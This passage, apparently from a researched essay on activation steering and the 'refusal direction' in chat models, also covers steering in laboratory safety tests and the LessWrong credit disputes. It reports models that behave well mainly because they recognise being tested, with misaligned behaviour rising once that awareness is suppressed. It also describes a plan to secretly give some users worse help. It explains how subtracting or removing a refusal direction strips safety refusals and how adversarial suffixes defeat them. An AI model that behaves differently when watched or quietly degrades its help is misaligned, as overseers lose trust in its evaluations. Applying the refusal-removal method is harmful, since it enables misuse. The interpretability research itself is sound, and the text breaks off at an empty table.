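A reply with marks of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and a zero on any mark makes the score zero. But the score doesn't reflect damage to the model's mathematical ability, factual knowledge, truthfulness or resistance to misuse. Yang and colleagues also measured these for 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall. Their figures for the smaller model, on 50 concepts, include the following:

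| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Share of the improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| DiffMean, a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

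DiffMean, the closest of the four methods to activation addition and its successor on Llama 2, had about a third of the effect of a prompt and did far more harm to the writing. In other languages it expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, to 0.58. It still has the advantage that Turner's team valued most, getting much of its full effect from only a few examples, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more data.

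Methods that train the vector generally had better trade-offs than those that compute it by subtraction. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training corrects the vector according to the text it produces, while a difference of averages only describes the activations. Prompting uses a skill that developers have worked hard to train into chat models. This may also explain why activation addition beat a prompt on the film reviews, if the Llama model in that test was a base model, which would lack that training.

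*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) introduced A-PSR, a steering method trained to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. Unlike a fixed vector, it varies its strength from token to token. The paper also found that, for the same layer, single-layer and all-layer methods learned vectors almost at right angles to each other. This makes steering vectors harder to interpret, because a vector can work well without being *the* direction in which a model represents a trait.

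For most everyday purposes, a prompt is the better choice for people who can say what they want, and fine-tuning is worth considering for those with plenty of examples and a lasting need. Steering is more attractive when examples are few or when someone needs to adjust the strength smoothly. The test by Yang and colleagues was limited to two fairly small models from one family, mostly at a single layer. It also concerned concepts that can be requested in a prompt, while some uses of steering require leaving the request out.

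### Steering in laboratories' safety tests

A model may behave well in a safety test only because it recognises the test. Telling the model that the situation is real does not help much, because the assurance could itself arouse suspicion. Steering can avoid this problem by weakening the model's representation of being tested without changing the text.

Anthropic used activation steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the experiment. Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and found that features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, had become active more often during post-training.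 They then steered the model along these features to see how its behaviour changed.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when steering suppressed the model's awareness of evaluation, and calls the second figure more believable. The increase is good evidence that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test. But 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Steering can also alter refusals and other safety behaviour, so some of the increase may be a side effect. Comparing the steering vector with random vectors of the same length, as Turner's team did for anger, would show how much.

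The practice continued in 2026, when Anthropic listed sparse autoencoder features among the tools it used to investigate Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical commentary, recounts that misaligned behaviour again increased when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested. Cooperation with human misuse and obedience to harmful operator instructions increased the most.

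Steering can also have effects that a vector's label doesn't suggest. Anthropic's researchers found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used vectors of this kind to test a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions made them less common. The "be nice" vector that Turner imagined would therefore not necessarily make a model safer.

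In June 2026 steering vectors briefly appeared in a product. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to make Claude Fable 5 less useful to people developing frontier AI models, using methods that included prompt modification and steering vectors. Users would not have been told that they were getting worse help. After a fierce reaction, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, and users can now see when such requests go to an older model.

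## A single direction for refusal: the post of April 2024

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, which the models usually do with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted on 27 April, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether an open chat model refuses. They found it by subtracting average activations, much as others had made steering vectors. But Turner's team had mostly tried to produce new behaviour, while Arditi's wanted to explain a behaviour that developers had already trained.

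### From a circuit to a feature

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso had begun studying refusal under Nina Rimsky in SPAR, another mentoring programme. The project continued in MATS, where Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervised it. At first the team looked for a refusal circuit, meaning the parts of the network that compute refusal and the connections between them. Nanda and Lieberum had already found a circuit like this for addition.

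One of the team's main tools was activation patching, which copies the activations of one part of the network from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the output changes. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, patching six attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) at a single token position was enough to induce refusal. The team found the rough outline of a circuit this way but learned little from it about how refusal works.

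Arditi and colleagues then stopped asking which parts of the model were involved and looked for a feature, a property that the model represents in its activations. They hypothesized that very different harmful requests all lead to the same intermediate feature, roughly "should refuse", which triggers the refusal. If so, adding the feature should make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model struggle to refuse at all. Researchers can test both predictions without knowing the circuit. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that the explanation was incomplete, because they didn't know how the model computes the feature from a harmful request or how it turns the feature into the words of a refusal.

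### Reading and adding the direction

To find the direction, the team ran each model on *n* harmful and *n* harmless requests. They recorded the residual stream *h* at one layer, usually at the last token before the reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(harmful) − (1/*n*) Σ *h*(harmless)

Each layer gives its own candidate for *r*, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests. Dividing *r* by its length gives the refusal direction *d*.

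Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, averaging (1, 7) over harmful requests and (−3, 4) over harmless ones. Then *r* is (4, 3), its length is 5, and *d* is (0.8, 0.6). The projection of a new request's activation onto *d* measures how strongly the direction is present in that activation. It is calculated the same way as the amount of praise in the earlier toy model.

| Request | Activation | Projection onto *d* |
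|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (1, 7) | 0.8 + 4.2 = 5 |
| Average harmless request | (−3, 4) | −2.4 + 2.4 = 0 |
| New request A | (2, 5) | 1.6 + 3 = 4.6 |
| New request B | (−2, 3) | −1.6 + 1.8 = 0.2 |
| New request C | (−6, 8) | −4.8 + 4.8 = 0 |

The model will probably refuse A and answer B. The activation for request C is by far the longest, but it is at right angles to *d*, so its projection onto *d* is zero.

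To induce refusal, the team raised the projection to its average on harmful requests. For request B, this means adding 4.8 × *d*, which moves the activation to (1.84, 5.88) and raises the projection to 5. A reader asked whether adding the whole vector *r* would work less well. Arditi answered that the results were about the same, because the projection of most harmless requests is already close to zero.

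They tested this on 128 ordinary instructions, changing the activations at only one layer, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list five books about machine learning because this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". Asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that gamification can be addictive. The team had not considered this effect when choosing the direction, so the test was fair. The result did not surprise them, and they noted that in 2023 Zou and colleagues had used a direction for harmfulness to raise one model's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points.

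Removing the direction weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, which suggests that the models normally rely on it.

### From the post to the NeurIPS paper

The team presented the post as a preview of a paper and wrote that they were still making the methods and evaluations more rigorous. They had counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases and used a second model to judge whether replies were harmful. One reader objected that a few sample replies couldn't show whether the intervention had damaged a model's other abilities. Arditi agreed and promised that the paper would include standard tests. He also wrote that the part of the method he was least satisfied with was how they chose the direction.

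*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) came out as a preprint on 17 June, seven weeks after the post. It appeared at an ICML workshop and then at the main NeurIPS conference. Rimsky and Daniel Paleka, whom the team had thanked for comments on the post, were now co-authors.

The paper established the result in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The post had already covered the same range of sizes, so the paper's main contribution was a set of checks. Intervening on the direction had little effect on scores in most tests of general ability. Wollschläger and colleagues later pointed out that the exception was TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

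The paper also used the direction to explain adversarial suffixes, an attack that other people had discovered. An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to a human reader, that an attacker adds to the end of a request so that the model will answer it. Arditi had described the first results in the comments under the post. The projection onto the refusal direction stays high within the request, because each token can attend only to earlier tokens and the suffix comes later. It falls sharply just before the reply, much further than with a random suffix of the same length. This is important evidence because it connects the direction to a failure that happens without anyone editing the activations.

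Arditi and colleagues described the work as an existence proof. They had shown that a direction with these effects exists, and thought that a better method might find a cleaner one. They used "refusal direction" as a convenient name and made no claim about what the direction represents, which might be harm, danger, or something people have no word for. They were also unsure whether the finding would hold for larger models or other kinds of training.

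### Many directions work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, disputed the word "single". They didn't subtract averages. They trained a vector step by step until it had the effects one would want from a refusal direction, including that adding more of it makes refusal more likely, with a penalty for changing replies to harmless requests. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, in the form of a cone:

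*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λ*ₙ**bₙ*, where no λ is negative and the *b*'s are at right angles to each other

In two dimensions, with *b*₁ = (1, 0) and *b*₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains every arrow between "right" and "up". The direction (0.8, 0.6) from the example would then be one of infinitely many that work. The cone excludes negative values of λ because they could cancel the effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random. The weakest of these directions performed worse as the number of dimensions grew, and for the smallest Gemma model performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Performance held up better in larger Qwen models. A plausible reason is that their residual streams have more dimensions, with 5,120 in the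 14-billion-parameter model against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

Two directions at right angles might still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues intervened on one such direction, the other appeared less strongly in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though each new direction had a weaker effect than the last.

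Training can find a vector that works even if the model never uses it. The sample refusals used in this training also came from the original difference of averages, so the new directions were trained to reproduce its effects, which may have made them more alike than separate mechanisms would be. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the first concern by showing that changes to the input text alone could suppress one of the independent directions, which means the model's ordinary processing does affect it.

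### Harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues had left open whether their direction represented refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the answer depends on the position in the prompt. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark its end, and the model begins its reply after those tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

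The models sometimes accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones, and these mistakes were the informative cases. At the last token of the user's request, their activations mostly resembled those of other requests that were equally harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those of other requests that got the same response. Subtracting average activations gave a direction for harmfulness at the first position and a direction for refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

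Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would produce opposite answers. They took harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

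This shows that the directions do different things, but not that the refusal direction has no effect on the model's judgement. "No" is also a way to refuse, so a push towards refusing could hide a small change of judgement towards "Yes". Zhao and colleagues wrote only that the direction may mainly carry surface-level signs of refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, drew a related conclusion about morality from OLMo-3, whose developers have released versions from throughout its training. The model's directions for refusing and for judging something wrong had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Its representation of moral content formed during pre-training, and later training only rotated it. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a similarity of 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model, compared with about 0.012 for two unrelated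 directions. This broadly supports the post's remark that refusal develops during fine-tuning, although the post went too far in saying that it develops exclusively then.

Zhao and colleagues used this separation to build a detector, Latent Guard, that flags a request based on how harmful the model represents it to be, whether or not the model would refuse it. On harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 by persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained specially for such screening, was right 17.8% of the time. Llama Guard 3 did better on requests hidden in ready-made attack templates, scoring 91.4% to Latent Guard's 53.5%.

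### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

The post dealt only with harmful requests, but chat models also decline questions that are incomplete, that they can't answer, or that assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles.

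Adding these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 test requests, chosen so that each model normally refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. The table gives the percentage of each group refused after steering, starting with the requests the model should refuse.

| Direction taken from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
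|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 and 100 | 99 and 100 | 94 and 97 |
| Requests for professional advice | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 97 and 100 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100 and 97 | 88 and 85 | 96 and 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 and 94 | 65 and 70 | 50 and 47 |

Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The comparison fits most of the table, but in Qwen the direction for incomplete requests barely changed either rate. At these strengths the models also refuse nearly everything, so the other directions can't differ much in their effects, although Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths.

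The manner of refusing did differ, however. With the direction for incomplete requests, models said briefly that they didn't understand, and with the one for requests that treat the model as human, they stressed that they were not human. One explanation, found with sparse autoencoders, is that the categories shared a small core of features and each also had its own features that affected the style. Removing the direction for harmful requests left many of the other kinds of refusal in place, so the shared core can't be the whole mechanism.

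Some of the differences between these directions may come from the topics of the requests. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this by writing 213 sets of four prompts that shared a topic and format. Each set contained a request for something the model couldn't know, a request for something it shouldn't provide, and a nearly identical version of each that it could answer. With this control, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, well above the typical figure in Joad and colleagues' comparison. The parts specific to each kind appeared mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason.

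A refusal that the user or developer has ordered seems to be different again. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) investigated how many directions are needed to reliably increase and decrease refusal while keeping the text coherent. For harmful requests, one direction was enough in both of the small models they tested, and directions computed in different ways could work. They also told the models to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions could not reliably control these refusals. But they computed those five from finished replies and the direction for harmful requests from the requests alone, so the method may explain part of the difference.

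The refusal direction can also vary by language. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, while the direction for Bashkir was almost perpendicular to it. The Bashkir signal peaked several layers later, so a researcher who checks only the best layer for English could easily miss it.

A narrower version of the title's claim still holds. In the open chat models that researchers have examined, one direction is enough to raise or lower the likelihood of refusing harmful requests. Many other directions would also work, and this one mainly reflects the decision to refuse and only partly covers refusals made for reasons other than harm. Most of the later studies used models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Models that reason before they reply may also work differently. Reblitz-Richardson found that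 GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning could lead the model to refuse or to comply, so a direction measured before the reasoning starts may matter less.

### Did publication add to the risk?

Arditi and colleagues concluded in the post that publishing their method did not add to the risk of misuse. Other researchers had already shown that anyone with a model's weights could cheaply undo its safety training by training it further on harmful examples. The developers of every model in the study had also released a base version without safety training. The team thought the result was scientifically important because it showed how brittle safety training was. They hoped it would inform decisions about releasing the weights of stronger models and encourage work on more robust methods.

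These arguments show that misuse was already possible, but they don't address how much easier it became. The paper's abstract presents the new technique as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning, which weakens the post's claim of no new risk. Nanda was more tentative under the post, where he wrote that they had not yet properly compared the costs. But he also mentioned a researcher who had published work on undoing safety training by fine-tuning, and who had now used the new technique to prepare data for safety testing. If a specialist found it more convenient, less skilled people probably would too. The paper's ethics statement says the work makes misuse slightly easier, which is more accurate than the post's claim.

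People outside research took up the technique. Joad and colleagues trace public methods for removing refusals to the 2024 finding, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that openly available software now automates the process. Neither fact shows how much harm followed, since many people who remove refusals only want a less cautious model. The potential harm also depends on what the model can do. In 2024, Nanda doubted that existing models could help terrorists make better biological weapons, but he expected later ones to be able to. A technique that was fairly harmless when it came out can therefore become more dangerous as models improve.

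The speed of publishing on a forum is a smaller part of the problem. The team released demonstration code with the post, so anyone who wanted to misuse the result had it seven weeks before the preprint. Waiting would have helped only if developers could have used those weeks to prepare, and they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A private warning during those seven weeks might have protected a few unreleased models, if their developers had a better method of safety training ready.

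## What commenters corrected, and the disputes over credit

Public criticism of the five posts began in the comments, where some readers fixed experiments or explained odd results. Others objected that a post had neglected earlier work, and these objections led to long disputes under the steering and refusal posts.

### Experiments and explanations from readers

Turner's team had failed to find a vector that made GPT-2-XL write French, but a reader found one for a smaller model, GPT-2-small. The reader took three sentences from Wikipedia, translated them into French, and split each sentence and its translation into matching phrases. The reader then wrote a version of each sentence for every point where it could switch from English to French. Adding the activations for these mixed sentences and subtracting those for the English originals made the model start writing something like French.

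Turner tried the same vectors on GPT-2-XL. At layer 20 they made the model switch to French fairly quickly, while at layer 6 they mostly garbled the text. But he estimated that the 56 additions together made up more than 90% of the activations they touched, which made him more sceptical of the recipe. The reader had fixed the failed example, but neither model wrote coherent French even without steering, and nobody had yet shown a model switching to French and continuing to make sense.

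Another reader got the method running on LLaMA-7B, a newer model from Meta. The "Love" and "Hate" example worked there, but the one about Rome and Paris did not.

A third reader doubted that every addition needs a matching subtraction, and tested this by rating outputs without knowing which vector had produced them. The reader judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, and judged each more coherent 13 times. The team replied that their rule came from early tests with other prompts, and that they had no experiment ready to cite. The reader's test was small and used a coefficient of 5, half the strength at which the post had reported trouble with "Love" alone, but it still shows that the rule had less support than the post implied.

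Readers also explained results that had puzzled the team. Turner had thought it 75% likely that adding only some of a steering vector's 1,600 entries would fail, because the shortened vector would point in a very different direction. Instead, the text became more about weddings, fairly smoothly, as the team included more entries. A reader who worked with high-dimensional geometry pointed out that two random vectors in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a shortened wedding vector remains much closer to the original than to the vector for an unrelated concept.

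The reader estimated mentally that the angle between a vector and its first half was 60°. For a typical vector the cosine is √(800/1600) ≈ 0.71, so the angle is 45°, which makes the argument stronger. The argument doesn't explain why, for one prompt, using 70% of the entries produced more wedding talk than using all of them. Another reader guessed that the full vector had overshot, and suggested varying its strength and the number of entries together to test this.

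A reader asked why the team had not averaged the differences over many pairs of prompts and added the result at every position. Rimsky and colleagues later did nearly this with Llama 2, and their method became influential. They may well have arrived at it independently, since researchers had used such averages in image models for years.

In a comment on the post by Nanda and Lieberum, dsj argued that the training algorithm AdamW caused grokking's sudden change, but later checked the argument and withdrew it. The argument used a model with 100 training examples and 101 weights, one for each example and one shared by all. The model could memorise by setting the first 100 weights to 1, or generalise by setting only the shared weight to 1. The weight vector has length √100 = 10 in the first solution and 1 in the second.

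Ordinary gradient descent would move mostly towards the shorter solution. AdamW divides each weight's steps by the usual size of its gradient, so it moves all the weights at the same speed and reaches an even mixture, with every weight at 0.5. dsj expected weight decay to shift this mixture towards the general solution later, producing a jump.

When dsj tested the model, the jump didn't happen. The rescaling that had produced the even mixture also equalised the resistance to weight decay, so nothing favoured the shared weight later. Training on random batches of ten examples did favour it, but from the start rather than later. These tests refuted the argument, but they didn't show that the choice of algorithm has no effect on grokking.

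Readers of the refusal post made smaller corrections. One noticed that the post wrongly listed a paper by Burns and colleagues among those that alter a model's activations, and Arditi agreed to fix the text. Another tried to measure whether removing the refusal direction had damaged Llama 3, but the test revealed little because it compared the altered model with a more heavily compressed copy of the original. Somebody else warned that compression harms Llama 3 unusually badly, so the original's worse perplexity (9.75, against 9.22 for the altered model) may have come from the compression.

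### Task arithmetic and the steering post

The dispute under the steering post was mainly about a method called task arithmetic. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, had steered models by adding vectors five months before Turner's team published, but they added them to the weights. They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted its old weights from its new ones to get a task vector, τ. Adding a multiple of τ to a model's weights, θ, gives an edited model:

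τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

θ(edited) = θ + λτ

A positive λ strengthens the behaviour and a negative λ weakens it. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut its toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxic output less, to 1.8%, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Adding two task vectors for different image recognition tasks gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models.

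A single multiplication shows how this differs from activation addition. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by 2, and fine-tuning on toxic text raises the multiplier to 2.5. The task vector is 0.5, and subtracting it from the original multiplier gives 1.5. Activation addition keeps the multiplier at 2 and adds a fixed amount, say −2, to the result.

| Input | Original output | After the weight edit | After activation addition |
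|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 16 | 12 | 14 |

The effect of the weight edit depends on the input, whereas activation addition makes the same change each time. The two methods overlap because many layers have weights called biases, which are constants that the layer adds whatever the input. In *ActAdd*, their announcement of the paper version, Turner's team described a steering vector as a bias added while the model runs. Adding one vector at every position would be equivalent to editing a layer's biases. The post's method added different vectors, and only at the first few positions, which a fixed bias cannot do.

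Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, began the dispute by asking for more thorough sections on related work. He had spent many minutes looking for a discussion of task arithmetic before finding one sentence in a footnote. Habryka replied that he had counted about ten related papers in the post. Hendrycks had missed most of them because a formatting break made the section appear to end after two. Hendrycks accepted this, but noted that the papers after the break were much older and that the post still discussed task arithmetic only in the footnote.

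Hendrycks also worried about the post's reception. A reader, Thomas Kwa, had called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen. Hendrycks asked how good the forum's readers were at spotting progress that appeared elsewhere, if researchers outside the alignment community had already published a similar idea.

Another commenter thought the methods were very different, because a task vector requires fine-tuning on a lot of data, while a steering vector requires no training and almost no data. Hendrycks asked whether the steering vector performed worse. The commenter agreed that a referee could reasonably request a direct comparison, for instance on toxicity.

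Habryka then pointed to one of Hendrycks's own papers, which gave most related works half a sentence at most. Hendrycks replied that the closer the earlier work is, the more comparison it needs, and that two methods need a good deal of comparison when they differ mainly in whether they alter weights or activations.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who posts as jsteinhardt, took Hendrycks's side. He couldn't tell whether the post was basically the same as the paper on task arithmetic, but assumed that it was. He objected that a moderator was nitpicking Hendrycks instead of engaging with the point.

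Turner replied that task arithmetic was very different from his team's method. The team had described the two as complementary in an earlier post about the mazes, and he found task arithmetic exciting. He thought task vectors would probably be more important if activation additions turned out to be good only for superficial changes of style. He had written the appendix on related work with Steinhardt's past criticism of LessWrong posts in mind, but he agreed to make the comparison clearer. The team moved references out of the footnotes and gave the appendix subheadings. In a new paragraph, they called task arithmetic a "dual" version of their method and explained that it needs fine-tuning.

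In a longer comment, Steinhardt granted that the post was more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong and that Hendrycks had focused too much on one paper. His broader objection was that researchers had long controlled models by finding a direction, through training or averaging, and then changing the weights or activations along it. Much of this work was on images. He thought Turner's team had adapted these ideas to a use that interested them, and that calling the result a new way of interacting with language models would mislead readers. Turner thanked him and expected the comment to improve both the post and the coming paper.

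The team had acknowledged earlier work on steering, and their method had a practical advantage over it. But Steinhardt was right that the post's language oversold its novelty to readers who didn't know the earlier work. He went too far in treating changes to weights and activations as nearly interchangeable. Later benchmarks found clear differences between steering and fine-tuning that can matter a lot in practice.

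### Representation engineering and the refusal post

The second dispute, in April 2024, was more hostile and concerned *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Andy Zou, Hendrycks and many colleagues, published six months before the refusal post. The paper describes how to find directions that track concepts such as honesty and how to change activations along them. Section 6.2 covers harmful requests.

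Zou and colleagues gave Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. They paired the instructions, subtracted the activations within each pair, and used a standard statistical method to find the main direction in which the differences varied. This direction distinguished new harmful instructions from harmless ones more than 90% of the time. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they added an adversarial suffix or an instruction to begin the answer with words of agreement, although both attacks often made the model comply. They concluded that the model still represented these requests as harmful, and that something else determined whether it complied.

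They then tried to make the model refuse more reliably. The simplest way is to add the harmfulness direction to every request. If positive readings along that direction mean harm, and two requests have readings of 3 and −1, adding 2 gives 5 and 1, so the harmless request now looks harmful too. Their piece-wise operator instead strengthens the model's existing judgement of each request, giving 5 and −3. They tested both methods on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. The figures are percentages.

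| Method | Harmful requests refused, no attack | Refused despite the instruction to agree | Refused despite the suffix | Harmless requests answered, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99 | 65 | 16 | 94 |
| Adding the direction | 99 | 78 | 81 | 86 |
| Piece-wise operator | 99 | 84 | 83 | 88 |

Hendrycks posted a comment from Zou under the refusal post. Zou wrote that section 6.2 of the paper "shows exactly this". Zou also pointed to a demonstration in the paper's code repository that used such a direction to make a model comply with a harmful request.

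Arditi replied that his team had drawn inspiration from the paper and had read section 6.2 carefully. They didn't consider it new to make a model refuse. Their main result was an intervention that consistently stopped models from refusing while keeping the replies coherent, and section 6.2 had no intervention to prevent refusal. The section also covered only one model, and its direction represented harmfulness, which the section had shown to be different from refusal. The team had not known about the demonstration, which used one prompt on one model. Arditi said they had tried a similar approach but couldn't get it to work consistently without making the text incoherent.

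Zou answered that weakening refusal only required reversing the sign of the direction, so experiments that strengthened or weakened refusal both showed that a single direction could control it. His reply, which Hendrycks had lightly edited, added that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct, although norms for blog posts are weaker. Readers quickly voted the reply down to −18. Hendrycks saw the downvotes as an attempt to bury an embarrassing oversight.

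On 29 April, two days after publishing, Arditi apologised for the omission. The team added a section on related work and removed the instructions for citing the post, to make clear that it was an informal write-up. They still rejected the charge of duplication. The next day Arditi added that Zou's first comment had not included the sentence "This should be cited" when he replied to it. He said he had been answering an accusation of duplication, and considered the request for a citation entirely reasonable. After Nanda agreed on social media that the earlier work was highly relevant, Hendrycks wrote that a fair citation in the paper would resolve the matter.

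Other readers also divided the question this way. One who knew all the post's authors thought Hendrycks and Zou deserved thanks for improving it, but that the talk of plagiarism was wrong, because changing an experiment and extending it to larger models is original work. Another, who had published an earlier forum post about weakening refusals by steering, listed what the new post added, including tests on many models and much less damage to other abilities. Hendrycks disputed most of the list. He noted that his paper had also tested removing a direction altogether and found no substantial benefit for this purpose.

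Section 6.2 supports Arditi on the main point. It shows that strengthening a harmfulness direction makes one model refuse more, which overlaps with half of the post's experiments, but it doesn't show that removing a direction makes models stop refusing. Reversing the sign is an obvious next step, but it could have failed, as the team's own earlier attempts had.

Section 6.1 of *Representation Engineering*, on emotions, is a closer precedent. Strengthening a direction for happiness in a Llama 2 chat model raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%, so weakening refusal by changing activations was not new in April 2024. But the model also became wildly excitable, and the experiment didn't identify a direction for refusal itself. Later work has reinforced the distinction between harmfulness and refusal that Arditi drew in his reply. Zhao and colleagues measured the two separately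 in 2025, and *HARC* (2026) proposes coupling their directions to make safety training more robust.

### What a post owes to earlier work

Both disputes stemmed from a disagreement about what kind of publication a forum post is. A moderator compared posting on LessWrong to submitting a paper to a journal, and saw comments about missing references as part of the review rather than complaints about a finished product. Another reader thought it silly to hold posts to a journal's standards. The researcher who had defended the refusal post argued that people should be free to share updates without surveying the literature.

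Hendrycks accepted this only for authors who don't expect others to cite their posts. He argued that if authors could claim credit for a post while ignoring earlier papers, everyone would have a reason to publish daily notes to get credit first, and careful researchers would lose out. His rule is reasonable, and the refusal team effectively adopted it when they removed their citation instructions. The steering post had also included citation instructions, which strengthened the case for holding it to academic standards.

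Before either dispute, Steinhardt had given a more practical reason for citing earlier work. When a post looked familiar, he couldn't tell whether it added something new, explained a known idea better, or reinvented the idea unknowingly. He usually stopped reading, so he read almost none of the AI posts on the site. He wanted a stronger norm of stating what a post builds on and what is new, even if people posted less as a result.

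### Comments compared with peer review

Commenters worked much faster than referees. The refusal team corrected their omission in two days, while authors who submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 waited eleven weeks for their first reports. Readers could also run the code and publish what they found, as with the French vector, and authors could question those readers directly. Referees seldom examine a paper's code this closely, and the public often doesn't see their exchanges with authors.

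Unlike a conference paper, however, a forum post isn't guaranteed a reviewer. Steinhardt claimed that everyone else with the expertise to raise Hendrycks's objection had given up on LessWrong or decided it wasn't worth their time. Hendrycks complained that people ganged up on him whenever he mentioned academic standards there. These are the impressions of two frustrated critics, both of whom had come back to comment. But if they are even partly right, a thread may lack objections only because the people best able to object aren't reading it. Downvotes make this worse by hiding hostile comments along with whatever is correct in them.

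Commenters also can't make authors run an experiment. A referee who wants a comparison with task vectors can recommend rejecting the paper until the authors run it. Under the steering post, even a commenter who defended the method agreed that the comparison was worth making, but the authors were free to add a paragraph instead. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* later reported toxicity tests on models such as Llama 3 and OPT, while Ilharco and colleagues had used GPT-2, so the two sets of results can't show which method works better.

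The evidence that comments changed the final papers is weaker than the evidence that they changed the posts. Turner expected Steinhardt's criticism to improve the steering paper, but his team gave other reasons for its most important concession, withdrawing the claim to the best results. Arditi wrote that the refusal paper's team was already planning the tests of general ability that readers asked for, and would have cited *Representation Engineering* anyway. Nanda, by contrast, said conference review made the grokking paper much clearer, though he thought a co-author deserved most of the credit.

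## How much time posting first gained

Three of the five posts became papers by largely the same people, and the posts appeared 150, 99 and 51 days before the preprints. The first papers on simulators and glitch tokens took much longer to appear and came partly or wholly from other people.

| Subject | Post | First preprint | Gap | Peer-reviewed version | Early follow-up or citation by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
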